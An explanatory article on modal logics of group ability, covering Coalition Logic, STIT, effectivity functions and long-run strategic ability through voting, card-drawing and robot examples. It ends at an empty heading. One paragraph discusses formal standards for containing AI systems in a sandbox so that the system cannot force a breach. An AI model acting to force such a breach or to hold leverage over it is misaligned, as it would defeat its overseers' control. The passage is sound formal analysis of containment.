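# Next-Step Ability and Strategic Ability in Modal Logics for Many Agents

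## Models of agents who act together and against each other

Modal logics of ability are formal languages for stating what an agent, or a group of agents, can bring about. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed them mainly since the 1980s, and have applied them to voting procedures, railway crossings and computer hardware, among other things. When only one agent acts and nothing else changes, the agent can bring about a result if one of its actions leads to it. When others act at the same time, the result of an action also depends on what they do, so it is less clear what it means for an agent or a group to be able to bring something about.

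The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) takes its example from the Council of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. France could not pass one alone. France and Belgium together could not either, though a proposal they both favoured might well go through if enough others happened to agree. France, Germany and Italy could: their twelve votes settled the matter, and it made no difference what the smaller members did. (Luxembourg is the odd case. The other countries' votes always add up to an even number, so its single vote could never lift a total from eleven to twelve.)

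In modal logics of group ability, a group "can" bring about a result only when its members have choices that secure it whatever everyone else does, as in the case of France, Germany and Italy. Two traditions led to this idea.

Philosophers came to the study of ability through the word "can". Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, considered whether abilities obey the same formal rules as ordinary possibility. One such rule is that if it is possible that A or B, then A is possible or B is possible. Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) gives an apparent counterexample for ability. Someone drawing blind from a pack of cards is able to draw a card that is red or black, but is not able to draw a red one or able to draw a black one. Some philosophers had concluded that the "can" of ability is not a modal operator, and Brown extended the usual semantics so that it could still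 be treated as one. In the same year Belnap and Perloff published a logic of "the agent sees to it that", from which the STIT family of logics takes its name. According to the survey by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), *Action theories*, STIT logics primarily describe what an agent actually does, and treat ability as the possibility of doing it.

In computer science, the starting point was systems with several active parts. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly 1999) introduced an operator for what a group can guarantee in one move, the core of what became Coalition Logic. Pauly wanted to analyse social procedures such as voting and cake-cutting with the methods that computer scientists apply to programs. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002, first version 1997), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed a language for "open" systems, whose behaviour depends on their surroundings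 as well as on their own state. Their logic, ATL, deals with what a group can secure over any number of moves. The two logics have nearly the same models, although *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko 2022) reports that they appeared independently.

### States, actions and coalitions

A modal operator, such as "necessarily", turns a sentence into another sentence. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap, 1991) gives "a sees to it that Q" as an operator that expresses agency. Whether the new sentence is true usually depends on more than whether the original is true, so the model needs more than one situation. The standard kind of model, which *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) sets out, has a set of states, an accessibility relation between them,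 and a record of which basic facts, called atomic propositions, hold at each state.

A sentence is then always true or false at a state. "The light is on" may be true at one state and false at the next. "Necessarily φ" is true at a state q if φ is true at every state accessible from q, and "possibly φ" is true at q if φ is true at one or more of those states.

For one agent, the relation of access can simply link each state to the states that the agent can reach by acting. The obvious extension has one such relation for each agent, and Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, explains why it fails. Suppose that agent 1 can act so as to reach state t, and agent 2 can act so as to reach state u. What happens if both act at once? The two relations, taken separately, leave this open. The remedy is to attach a next state to each combination of actions, and this is what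 a concurrent game structure does. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents, 1, …, k;
- a set of states;
- a set of atomic propositions, with a record of which of them are true at each state;
- for each agent and each state, a non-empty set of actions available to that agent there;
- a transition function δ, which assigns exactly one next state δ(q, a₁, …, aₖ) to each state q and each combination of actions available at q, one action per agent.

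At each state all agents choose an action at the same time and δ determines the next state, and this repeats forever. An agent with nothing to decide has a single action, so games in which the players take turns are a special case. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train and a gate controller at a crossing. The train requests entry, the controller grants, refuses or delays it, and at every state only one of the two has more than one action.

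An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a voter or a processor. Jamroga goes through the features that people commonly ascribe to agents, including autonomy, goals, intelligence and rationality, and finds that only acting is essential. A coalition is any set of agents that we consider as acting together, whether or not they have agreed on anything. The set of all agents and the empty set are both coalitions.

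A joint action for a coalition C is a choice of one available action for each member. It usually leaves several next states possible, since the next state also depends on the other agents' actions. Out(q, a_C) is the set of states that can follow q when C chooses the joint action a_C. If C contains every agent, this set has one element. The empty coalition has one joint action, which is to do nothing, and its outcome set contains every state that can follow q.

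The definition assumes seriality, independence and determinism, which *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) lists and then drops. Seriality means that the agents always have an available action. Independence means that any actions available to the agents individually are also available in combination. Determinism means that a combination of actions, one for each agent, allows only one next state.

Independence is perhaps the easiest assumption to doubt. Herzig and colleagues imagine two people in front of a door too narrow for both to go through at once. Each can go through if the other waits. Both can try at the same time, however, so the model can make "try to enter" the available action and let the transition function determine what happens when both try. Goranko's overview *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents* (2023) similarly preserves determinism by adding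 a fictitious agent, nature, whose actions settle whatever the real agents leave to chance. However, it matters whether nature is officially one of the agents, because Coalition Logic has different valid formulas depending on whether one admits nondeterministic models.

### The junction game

The junction game is a small example with two agents and five states: start, left, right, goal and fail. In every state, both agents can choose l or r. At start, agent 2's choice alone decides whether play moves to left or right. At left and right, only agent 1's choice has any effect. At left, l leads to goal and r to fail, while at right, r leads to goal and l to fail. Play never leaves goal or fail.

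The table gives the next state for each combination, with agent 1's action first.

| State | (l, l) | (l, r) | (r, l) | (r, r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | right | left | right |
| left | goal | goal | fail | fail |
| right | fail | fail | goal | goal |
| goal | goal | goal | goal | goal |
| fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Each state also has an atomic proposition of the same name, true there and nowhere else.

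At start, agent 2 can choose action l to ensure that the next state is left, whichever action agent 1 picks. Agent 1 cannot ensure this, because agent 2's r leads to right in either case. So the game contains Brown's card puzzle, because at start agent 1 can trivially ensure that the next state is left or right, but can ensure neither left nor right individually.

### One choice against all choices

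Each of these verdicts depends on whether C has a choice that guarantees the result whatever the other agents choose. For a single step, this means that C has a joint action whose outcome set contains only states where the result is true.

The order of "there is" and "for all" matters, as *Logic for Social Software* (Pauly 2001) illustrates with a three-player game. Player 1 picks l or r, player 2 picks l, m or r, and player 3 picks one of two tables of outcomes. Whatever player 3 does, the outcome is s₂ exactly when player 1 picks l and player 2 picks m, or player 1 picks r and player 2 picks l. So player 2 has an answer that yields s₂ for every choice of the others, but no single choice that yields s₂ against all of theirs. Social choice theorists call the first, weaker power β-effectivity and the second, stronger one α-effectivity. Player 2 has only β-effectivity for s₂, while the coalition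 of players 1 and 2 has α-effectivity, since they can agree to pick r and l respectively. Coalition Logic and ATL build on α-effectivity.

A list of the possible courses of events is not enough to work out who can do what, as an example from Alur and colleagues shows. A process controls a variable x, which starts out false, and at any step the process may make it true permanently. The environment controls a variable y. In one version of the game, the environment sets y independently of x. In another, it may make y depend on the new value of x, for instance by copying it. Both versions permit the same sequences of states, but the environment can keep x and y equal at all times only in the second.

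Alur and colleagues also describe the pattern as a contest. In each round, a protagonist chooses actions for the members of C, and an antagonist who sees this choice then chooses for everybody else. C has the ability if the protagonist can win against every antagonist. The other agents may in fact be friendly or poorly informed, but C's success must not depend on that. When C lacks an ability, the others do not necessarily have the power to stop C. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, and neither can guarantee a win.

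Enqvist and Goranko call this demanding standard "somewhat extreme", since real agents have goals of their own and are seldom pure adversaries. It also misses an ordinary sense of "can" that Herzig and colleagues trace to Kenny. An expert darts player can hit the bullseye in the sense that, under normal conditions, the player usually succeeds when trying, but success is not guaranteed whatever happens. Herzig and colleagues do not think that any logic has captured this sense satisfactorily. The advantage of the strict notion, as Alur and colleagues point out, is that if a component of a computer system can secure a result in the strict sense, then so can any larger system that contains it. The mere possibility of a result does not carry over, because the rest of the larger system may prevent it.

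### Notation

Single-step ability and long-run ability have different operators. The long-run operator is used with temporal operators, which describe infinite sequences of states, and it involves strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every situation it may meet, and a joint strategy consists of one strategy for each member of a coalition.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
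| ⟨C⟩φ | C has a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ | C has a joint strategy that makes φ true now or at some later time, whatever the other agents do |
| Xφ | φ is true in the next state |
| Fφ | φ is true now or at some later time |
| Gφ | φ is true now and always |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true now or at some later time, and φ is true at every state until then |

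Formulas that name particular agents usually omit the set brackets. In the junction game, ⟨2⟩left means that agent 2 has an action that takes play to left in the next step, whatever agent 1 does. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F goal means that agent 1 has a strategy that eventually takes play to goal, whatever agent 2 does. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬fail means that agents 1 and 2 have a joint strategy that keeps play out of fail forever.

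Symbols vary in the literature. Pauly wrote ⟨C⟩φ in 1999 and [C]φ in the 2001 thesis, with the same meaning. Alur and colleagues write X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a box.

With the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every possible course of events", since the coalition has no members to narrow them down. With the coalition of all agents, the long-run operator means "on some possible course of events". Older temporal logics had only these two extremes. Alur and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a memory protocol for a multiprocessor machine called Gigamax, whose designers wanted to ensure that no processor a could be permanently shut out of a memory cell. In the older language, the specification required only that, at every reachable state, a could still get to read the cell and get to write to it if all the processors cooperated. The stronger formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F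 write) requires that, at every reachable state, a has a strategy for reading the cell and a strategy for writing to it, no matter what the other processors do.

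## Ability as control over the next step

One simple analysis treats "can" as a kind of possibility, on which an agent is able to do something if it does so in at least one possible situation of the right sort. Theories differ on which situations count. For instance, the situations may have to share the actual past and the laws of nature, or certain stable facts about the agent. Kenny had two objections to any analysis of this kind.

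One objection to analyzing ability as possibility is that it counts luck as ability. Kenny's hopeless darts player "may, once in a lifetime, hit the bull" without having the ability to hit it. If whatever actually happens is possible, then on this analysis a single lucky hit implies the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that a defender of the analysis can answer that the rule "if A is true, then A is possible" belongs to many modal logics, but not to K, the weakest of the standard ones. In K, the actual situation need not be among those that count as possible, so a lucky hit does not imply the ability.

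The card puzzle is harder to answer, because moving to K does not resolve it. Suppose that drawing a red or black card is possible. Then there is a possible situation in which the agent draws a card that is either red or black. If it is red, then drawing a red card is possible, and if it is black, then drawing a black card is possible. This argument holds whatever we require of the possible situations. Kenny concluded that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

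Brown replied by replacing single situations with sets of them. In *On the logic of ability*, "X can bring it about that A" is true if there is a relevant cluster of possible worlds such that A is true at every world in the cluster. We can think of a cluster as everything that might follow from one course of action. When someone draws a card blind from the pack, the cluster for that action contains worlds where the card is red and worlds where it is black. "Red or black" is true throughout the cluster, but neither "red" nor "black" is. Similarly, the darts player might miss with any throw, so every cluster contains misses, and a lucky hit at one world in a cluster is not enough for ability.

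In a concurrent game structure, the clusters are the outcome sets Out(q, a_C), one for each joint action of the coalition.

Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility* (2020), traces many problems of the possibility analysis to its treatment of accidental performance as proof of ability. Clusters avoid this by recording which worlds the agent cannot choose between, but they presuppose a list of the agent's courses of action. A more recent account by Mandelkern and others has a similar gap. It holds that an agent is able to do A if there is some "practically available" action such that the agent would do A if it tried to perform that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account does not explain what makes an action practically available. Game models do not explain this either, since whoever builds the model decides which actions each agent has. The logics below therefore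 describe what follows from having certain options without explaining what it is to have one.

Brown's "can" also differs from necessity in a normal modal logic, where ψ is necessary whenever φ and "φ implies ψ" are both necessary. The corresponding rule for ability fails at the start of the junction game. Agent 2 can make left true by choosing l. Agent 2 can also make "if left, then goal" true by choosing r, because play then moves to right, where left is false and the conditional is therefore true. But agent 2 cannot make goal true in the next state. The rule fails because the two guarantees come from different actions, and agent 2 can perform only one of them.

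### Choices and histories

STIT logics have the same "some choice, every result" pattern, but build it from two separate operators. Their models are trees of moments that branch towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course of events. Many histories may pass through the same moment, and a sentence about the future can be true on one and false on another, so STIT theorists evaluate sentences at a moment together with a history through it.

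At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the histories through that moment into cells that do not overlap. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one cell, but does not settle which history in the cell will come about. A coalition's choice confines the future to the overlap of its members' cells. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, use these truth clauses for a moment m and a history h:

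- □φ, "it is settled that φ", is true if φ is true at m on every history through m. ◇φ is true if φ is true at m on at least one of them.
- [C cstit: φ], "C sees to it that φ", is true if φ is true at m on every history in the cell that C chooses on h. (The c is for the philosopher Brian Chellas.)
- Xφ is true if φ is true at the next moment on h.

Suppose that, on the actual history, the hopeless darts player is about to hit the bull. Then "next, a hit" is true. But the same cell also contains histories on which the same throw misses, so the player does not see to it that there is a hit next. If every cell open to the player contains a history on which the player misses, then the player could not see to it either.

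Broersen and colleagues translate the Coalition Logic formula ⟨C⟩φ as ◇[C cstit: Xφ], read as "possibly, C sees to it that next φ". The ◇ selects a history, and with it one of C's present choices. The cstit operator then requires Xφ to hold on every history that this choice leaves open. Any coalition formulas inside φ are translated the same way, and an atomic proposition p becomes □p, because in STIT models even present facts can differ between histories through the same moment. STIT also has strategies, which extend over many moments, but this translation uses only one choice by C.

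To make the two kinds of model match, Broersen and colleagues add the assumptions that time proceeds in separate steps without end and that the choices of all the agents together leave open exactly the histories that pass through one next moment. They do not need to add independence, because STIT theorists already assume that any combination of choices, one for each agent, leaves at least one history open.

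The translation also helps to explain why "can" is not a normal operator. Both □ and cstit are normal and obey S5, one of the strongest familiar modal logics. Normality fails only when a "some" is placed in front of an "every", as in the translation of "can".

Under the cstit clause, everybody always sees to it that two and two make four, since this is true on every history. Belnap and Horty's *The deliberative stit* (1995) studies a "deliberative" operator, which also requires that φ is not already settled. Coalition Logic follows the more permissive cstit, so each coalition "can" bring about whatever is bound to happen anyway.

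### Coalition Logic

The formulas of Coalition Logic are built from atomic propositions, "not", "and", and an operator ⟨C⟩ for each coalition C. The logic has no separate operators for time or for what a coalition actually does.

Pauly's semantics uses effectivity functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they come from work by Moulin and Peleg on voting in committees. An effectivity function for a state q, written E_q, assigns to each coalition C a family of sets of states. A set X is in E_q(C) if C can guarantee that the next state will be in X. In a concurrent game structure, this means that C has a joint action a_C at q such that every state in Out(q, a_C) is in X. The truth clause is then:

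⟨C⟩φ is true at q if and only if the set of all states where φ is true belongs to E_q(C).

Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini give an example in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* in which two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The outcome is s₁ if both choose Bach, s₃ if both choose Stravinsky, and s₂ if they choose differently. Either person can force the outcome into {s₁, s₂} by choosing Bach, which rules out a joint evening of Stravinsky, or into {s₂, s₃} by choosing Stravinsky, which rules out a joint evening of Bach. Neither can force a single outcome alone, but together they can force any of the three.

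The table gives Pauly's axioms for the logic, except the laws of ordinary propositional logic. N is the set of all agents and S the set of all states. ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and ⊥ one that is always false.

| Name | Axiom | Condition on E | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ⟨C⟩(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨C⟩φ | If X is in E(C) and Y contains X, then Y is in E(C) | If C can secure φ and ψ together, C can secure φ |
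| Liveness | ¬⟨C⟩⊥ | The empty set is not in E(C) | No coalition can secure the impossible |
| Safety | ⟨C⟩⊤ | S is in E(C) | Every coalition can secure what is true in any case |
| Superadditivity | (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no common member | If X is in E(C) and Y is in E(D), then their overlap is in E(C ∪ D) | Separate coalitions can join forces and secure both results |
| N-maximality | ¬⟨∅⟩¬φ → ⟨N⟩φ | If the complement of X is not in E(∅), then X is in E(N) | If φ is not bound to be false next, all agents together can make it true |

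The two rules of inference are modus ponens and a rule that lets us replace a formula inside ⟨C⟩ with a provably equivalent one. Pauly proved that this system is complete, so every formula that is true at all states of all the models is derivable in it. He also showed that deciding whether a formula can be true in some model is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, but no fast method for solving them is known. Pauly attributes the difficulty to the agents' power to combine their actions, without which the problem would only be NP-complete.

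Superadditivity implies, for example, that a coalition never loses abilities when it gains members. If C can secure φ, the new members can at least secure ⊤, so the enlarged coalition can secure φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ.

Superadditivity also prevents two disjoint coalitions, meaning coalitions with no common member, from forcing contradictory results:

1. Suppose that C can secure φ, and that D, which is disjoint from C, can secure ¬φ.
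2. By superadditivity, C ∪ D can secure φ ∧ ¬φ.
3. This is equivalent to ⊥, so C ∪ D can secure ⊥.
4. By liveness, no coalition can secure ⊥. So the supposition was false.

The coalitions have to be disjoint. In a majority vote among three people, voters 1 and 2 can pass a motion, and voters 2 and 3 can defeat it. The two coalitions cannot both use their power at once, because voter 2 would have to vote both ways.

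The axioms also imply a weaker form of the principle in Kenny's card puzzle. *A minimal coalition logic* includes an equivalent axiom system with the formula ⟨C⟩(φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ ∨ ⟨N⟩ψ). If C has an action that guarantees φ or ψ, then either that action also guarantees φ, or the others can respond so that φ is false and ψ must be true. In the second case, all agents together can bring about ψ. When C is N, the set of all agents, the formula is the principle that Kenny rejects: if all agents together can secure φ or ψ, they can secure φ or they can secure ψ. In the card example, the person drawing cannot secure a red card alone, but could do so together with whatever settles the order of the pack. In Coalition Logic, ability and possibility differ only when something outside the coalition affects the result, so if a model has only one agent, that agent's ability is ordinary possibility.

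### Which effectivity functions come from games?

An effectivity function is called "playable" if it satisfies all five conditions in the table. Pauly's representation theorem was meant to show that the playable functions are exactly those that arise from strategic games, in which each player chooses an action and the combination of actions fixes one outcome. This would let logicians work with effectivity functions directly, without modeling the players' actions.

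Every game gives rise to a playable function. Goranko and colleagues showed that the converse fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force exactly the infinite sets of numbers, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers. This function is playable. For instance, an infinite set remains infinite after we remove finitely many numbers, as superadditivity requires. But no game has this function. In a one-player game, each action leads to one outcome, so the player would be able to force some particular number. Here the player can force only infinite sets, such as the even numbers.

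The error in Pauly's proof concerns the empty coalition. To show that a coalition can force X in the constructed game, the proof has the coalition's members choose strategies aimed at X, but the empty coalition has no members.

Goranko and colleagues corrected the theorem by adding a condition. A playable function is "truly playable" if there is a smallest set that the empty coalition can force, namely the set of all outcomes that can occur. Equivalently, whenever all agents together can force a set X, they can force some particular outcome in X. The truly playable functions are exactly those that come from games. With finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so Pauly's theorem is correct for finite models.

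The correction from playable to truly playable models does not change which formulas of Coalition Logic are valid, so Pauly's axioms remain complete. Expressing the difference requires a richer language. Goranko and colleagues also show that a playable function that matches no game can still match a game with one additional player, the "decider", who chooses among the outcomes that the others leave open. Adding this player does not change the powers of any non-empty coalition of the original players.

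### What a coalition cannot do

The formula ¬⟨C⟩φ means that C cannot guarantee φ. The other agents are then β-effective for ¬φ, but they may be unable to guarantee it. In matching pennies, for example, agent 1 cannot guarantee that the coins match, and agent 2 cannot guarantee that they differ.

When C cannot guarantee φ, the other agents may also be unable to guarantee ¬φ, but only if at least two agents have a choice of actions at that state. If only one agent has more than one action, the side it belongs to decides the next state alone, so either C can guarantee φ or the others can guarantee ¬φ. C's inability also implies the others' ability when C is the set of all agents. If all agents together cannot guarantee φ, then φ is false in every possible next state, and even the empty coalition can guarantee ¬φ.

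In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) introduces an operator for inability, defined as ¬⟨C⟩φ. The operator adds no expressive power to Coalition Logic, but Wang uses it to set out the laws of inability, some of which are easy to get backwards. If a coalition cannot secure a result, no smaller group within the coalition can either. However, two agents who cannot secure a result separately may be able to do so together, as when a safe opens only if both turn their keys. A coalition that cannot secure a result also cannot secure a stronger one that implies it, but a coalition that cannot secure the stronger result may still be able to secure the weaker one.

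In a second paper, *Beyond Ability* (2026), Wang argues that ¬⟨C⟩φ does not distinguish between two different positions. A coalition that cannot force φ may still be able to force ¬φ, or it may be unable to force either, which Wang calls "full inability". In the early European Economic Community, for example, France and Belgium could not pass a Commission proposal, but they could block one, since the other members had only eleven of the twelve votes needed. France alone could do neither. France, Germany and Italy together could do both, which Wang calls "full control". If a coalition has full control over φ, then everyone outside it has full inability, because disjoint coalitions cannot force contradictory results. In matching pennies, both players have full inability, so neither has full control.

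Wang suggests that full inability could serve as a standard for containing AI systems. Under this standard, a contained system should be unable to force either a breach or the absence of one, since it might use the latter power as leverage. This seems too strong as a general requirement. If a sandbox is so secure that no combination of actions leads to a breach, then every coalition, including the contained system, can trivially guarantee that there is no breach, so the sandbox fails the standard. The formula ¬⟨C⟩breach is enough to prevent the system from forcing a breach, and ⟨∅⟩¬breach is the right formula for ruling out breaches altogether.

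### Dropping the assumptions about moves

All of this relies on seriality, independence and determinism. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju argue that none of the three holds in general.

Seriality is the least troublesome assumption. A game of rock-paper-scissors ends once somebody wins, and the players then have no further moves. A modeller can still give them a "do nothing" action that leaves the state unchanged. Li and Ju accept that this seems harmless, although the game then never officially ends.

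Determinism fails if two people each throw a die and the higher number wins. Even together, they cannot choose the winner, so N-maximality is false of them. The usual remedy is to add nature as another agent. Li and Ju reply with an example from Sergot, in which two people can throw a vase out of a window and the vase may or may not break. If it breaks, it seems strange to think that nature helped break it. This is a fair objection to the word "agent", but it matters less for claims about what the two people can do, because nature is outside every coalition they can form and adding it does not change their abilities.

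Independence makes a greater difference. Li and Ju describe two workers, Adam and Bob, trapped in a laboratory with a leaking container of toxic gas. If there are two masks, each can guarantee his own survival, and together they can guarantee that both survive. If there is only one mask, either man can put it on, but they cannot both do so. The modeller could treat the actions as attempts, as with the narrow door. Li and Ju object that every joint action would then be available, even though it makes sense to say that two people cannot sit on one chair at the same time. It would also often be unclear what happens when both try.

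In their own models, a joint action is available to a coalition C if it is compatible with at least one combination of actions by the other agents. ⟨C⟩φ means that C has an available joint action after which φ is true, whatever compatible actions the others take. In the case with one mask, Adam can secure his own survival and Bob can secure his, but together they cannot secure both, so superadditivity fails.

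The proof that disjoint coalitions cannot force contradictory results therefore fails too. Adam can guarantee "Adam wears the mask", because nobody else can wear it if he does. Bob can guarantee "Adam does not wear the mask" by wearing it himself. Both formulas are true at the same state, though only one of the two men can use his power. The weaker models allow more natural descriptions of some situations, but they also weaken the notion of ability, since Adam's guarantee fails if Bob takes the mask.

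Li and Ju's minimal logic retains liveness and the principle that larger coalitions can do at least as much as smaller ones. It also has a form of monotonicity: if φ is bound to imply ψ in the next state, then whoever can secure φ can secure ψ. Adding one axiom for each of the three assumptions yields Coalition Logic. In *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, Li and Ju (2024) consider the eight logics obtained by keeping or dropping each assumption, and prove by a single method that all eight have complete axiom systems.

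N-maximality, which logicians usually associate with determinism, also requires seriality. If nobody has a move, the empty coalition cannot guarantee ¬φ, but all agents together cannot bring about φ either. Li and Ju therefore use the formula ⟨C⟩(φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ ∨ ⟨N⟩ψ) as their axiom for determinism. They do not recommend any single one of the eight logics for every purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players' choices do not interfere with each other and always determine a result, so independence and determinism are both reasonable.

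## Why control over the next step is not enough

In all eight logics, ⟨C⟩φ is about a single move. Newer logics often start from one move too. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026), which covers what individual agents can force, enable or determine, leaves temporal operators to future work. But many abilities that people care about take more than one move to exercise.

Jamroga adapts an example from research on automated planning, with three workers, a rocket and a piece of cargo. The rocket flies between London and Paris, and each flight empties its tank. Worker 1 can load, unload or fly the rocket, worker 2 can unload, and worker 3 can load or refuel. Each worker can also do nothing. If some workers load while others unload, the majority prevails, and a flight overrides all other actions.

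Suppose the cargo is in London and the rocket is in Paris with an empty tank. Workers 1 and 3 can get the cargo to Paris whatever worker 2 does, but they need six moves: refuel, fly to London, refuel, load, fly back and unload. Worker 2 also acts at every move and may try to unload the cargo, so workers 1 and 3 load it together, which gives them the majority, and then leave at once. The formula ⟨1,3⟩(cargo in Paris) is false at the beginning, even though the two workers can bring the cargo to Paris.

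An agent may also be able to guarantee a result at the next step but not maintain it. Suppose the cargo is in Paris and the rocket is in London with a full tank. Worker 3 can guarantee that the cargo will still be in Paris after the next move, because the rocket has to get there before anyone can load it. But worker 3 cannot keep the cargo there, since worker 1 can fly to Paris and then load it. If the tank is empty, worker 3 can keep the cargo in Paris forever by never refuelling, since nobody else can refuel. The formula ⟨3⟩(cargo in Paris) is true in both situations, so it does not distinguish between them.

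The argument that Coalition Logic cannot express long-run abilities in general has three premises:

1. Agents exercise many abilities over several moves, and other agents act in between.
2. Whether ⟨C⟩φ is true at a state depends only on the states that can immediately follow it.
3. A formula with next-step operators nested n deep covers only n moves.

Coalition Logic therefore has no single formula for "C can eventually make p true" or for "C can keep p true forever".

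The rocket example supports the first premise, and the second is just the truth clause for ⟨C⟩. The third needs a proof, because it might seem that a formula combining nested operators, negations and different coalitions could describe what happens beyond n moves.

### A chain and a loop

The depth of a formula is the largest number of next-step operators nested inside one another. For example, ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩goal has depth 2, and ⟨1⟩left ∧ ⟨2⟩left has depth 1.

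For any number n, we can build two models, a chain and a loop. The chain has states c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₊₁, where each state leads to the next and the last leads back to itself. The atomic proposition p is true only at cₙ₊₁. The loop has a single state d, which leads back to itself, and p is false there. No other atomic proposition is true anywhere in either model, and every agent has only one action at each state.

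The claim is that a formula of depth at most k has the same truth value at d as at every chain state that is more than k steps away from the p-state. The proof goes up one level of depth at a time:

1. A formula of depth 0 contains only atomic propositions, "not" and "and". Every chain state before the last has the same atomic propositions as d, so the formula has the same value at both.
2. Suppose that the claim holds for depth k. Take a formula ⟨C⟩ψ, where ψ has depth at most k, and a chain state that is more than k + 1 steps away from the p-state. The state that follows it is more than k steps away, so ψ has the same value there as at d.
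3. Since every state has only one successor, ⟨C⟩ψ is true at the chain state exactly when ψ is true at the state that follows it. Likewise, ⟨C⟩ψ is true at d exactly when ψ is true at d. So ⟨C⟩ψ has the same value at both. Combining such formulas with "not" and "and" cannot create a difference.
4. The first state of the chain, c₀, is n + 1 steps away from the p-state. So every formula of depth at most n has the same value at c₀ and d.

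No formula means "C can eventually make p true". Such a formula would have a finite depth n, so it would have the same value at c₀ and d in the pair of models for that n. But p is bound to become true in the chain, so every coalition can eventually make it true there, while no coalition can in the loop. For the same reason, no formula means "C can keep p false forever", which is true in the loop and false in the chain. Exchanging p and "not p" in this argument shows that no formula means "C can keep p true forever" either.

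No agent has a real choice in these models, but the proof does not depend on this. Suppose that agent 1 can either go on to the next state of the chain or return to c₀, and has two corresponding actions in the loop that both lead back to d. Agent 1 can now reach p by going on at every step, though p is no longer inevitable. Returning to c₀ only takes agent 1 further from p, so formulas of the required depth still have the same truth value at every possible next state as at d, and the proof still works.

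### Keeping a carriage away from a position

The loop is an extreme case of something remaining true forever, since nothing can change there. In an example that Jamroga uses throughout the book, agents have to act to keep things as they are. Two robots stand at a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. At each step, both robots choose whether to push or wait. Robot 1 pushes clockwise, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and robot 2 pushes the other way with equal force, so the carriage moves only if exactly one of them pushes.

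Suppose that the carriage is at position 0 and robot 1 wants to keep it away from position 1 forever. Robot 1 can do this by waiting whenever the carriage is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2:

| Carriage at | Robot 1 | If robot 2 waits | If robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | waits | stays at 0 | moves to 2 |
| 2 | pushes | moves to 0 | stays at 2 |

All four outcomes leave the carriage at position 0 or 2, where the strategy again specifies an action, so the carriage never reaches position 1. Robot 2 can do the same by pushing at 0 and waiting at 2. Since the track is symmetrical, either robot can keep the carriage away from any position it does not already occupy.

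In the notation for long-run ability, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is true at position 0, meaning that robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever. Coalition Logic can express this only for a fixed number of moves. For example, ¬pos1 ∧ ⟨1⟩(¬pos1 ∧ ⟨1⟩¬pos1) means that the carriage is not at position 1 now and that robot 1 can keep it away for the next two moves. Each further move requires another ⟨1⟩ operator.

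Robot 2 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever, so robot 1 cannot ensure that it ever gets there. The same is true with the robots swapped. Either robot alone can keep the carriage out of any one position other than its present one, but neither can force it into a new position. Together they can move it to any position or hold it in place.

### What other agents add

Jamroga also describes a version of the example in which robot 2 has no influence on the carriage. Robot 1 can then move the carriage from position 0 to position 2 by pushing twice. An agent alone in a deterministic world can reach a goal exactly when there is a path to it, because the agent can choose every step.

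With both robots active, the path from 0 through 1 to 2 still exists, and the carriage follows it if robot 1 pushes twice while robot 2 waits. But robot 1 can no longer ensure that this happens, because robot 2 can keep the carriage away from position 2 forever.

The older temporal logics can only express what happens on some course of events or on every course, so they do not capture ability. Jamroga illustrates this with the sentence "the voter can vote, and can refrain from voting". The older logics can express that the voter votes on one possible course of events and does not vote on another, which would be true even if an official at the door decided who got in. They cannot express that the voter is able to vote and able to refrain.

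Control over individual moves also does not guarantee control over the result. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, describes a game in which player 1 either ends the game with outcome s₁ or lets player 2 choose between s₃ and s₄. At each stage one player fully controls the next state, but neither player controls the final outcome, because player 1 cannot force s₃ and player 2 cannot prevent s₁.

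A coalition can also have more power over the result than over the next step. In another of Pauly's games, player 1 decides whether player 2 or player 3 will choose among a, b and c. Players 2 and 3 have no influence on the next state, but together they can force any of the three outcomes by agreeing that whoever gets the choice will pick it. Player 1 can also force any outcome together with either of the others. So any two of the three players can determine the result, as in a majority vote.

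### How far nesting reaches

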